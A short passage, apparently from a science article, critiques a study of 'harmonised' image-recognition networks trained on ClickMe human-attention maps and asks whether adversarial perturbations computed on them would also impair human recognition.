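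Some of that improvement is unsurprising, because the researchers used ClickMe maps both to train these networks and to score them. The maps also record where people look for information, not what they see there. Static confined to a monkey's face would match the map well, yet people might still recognise the monkey. Linsley and colleagues didn't show the attacked pictures to anyone, so it remains a prediction that attacks on harmonised networks would impair people too. An experiment like Gaziv and colleagues', but with perturbations computed on harmonised networks, could test it.
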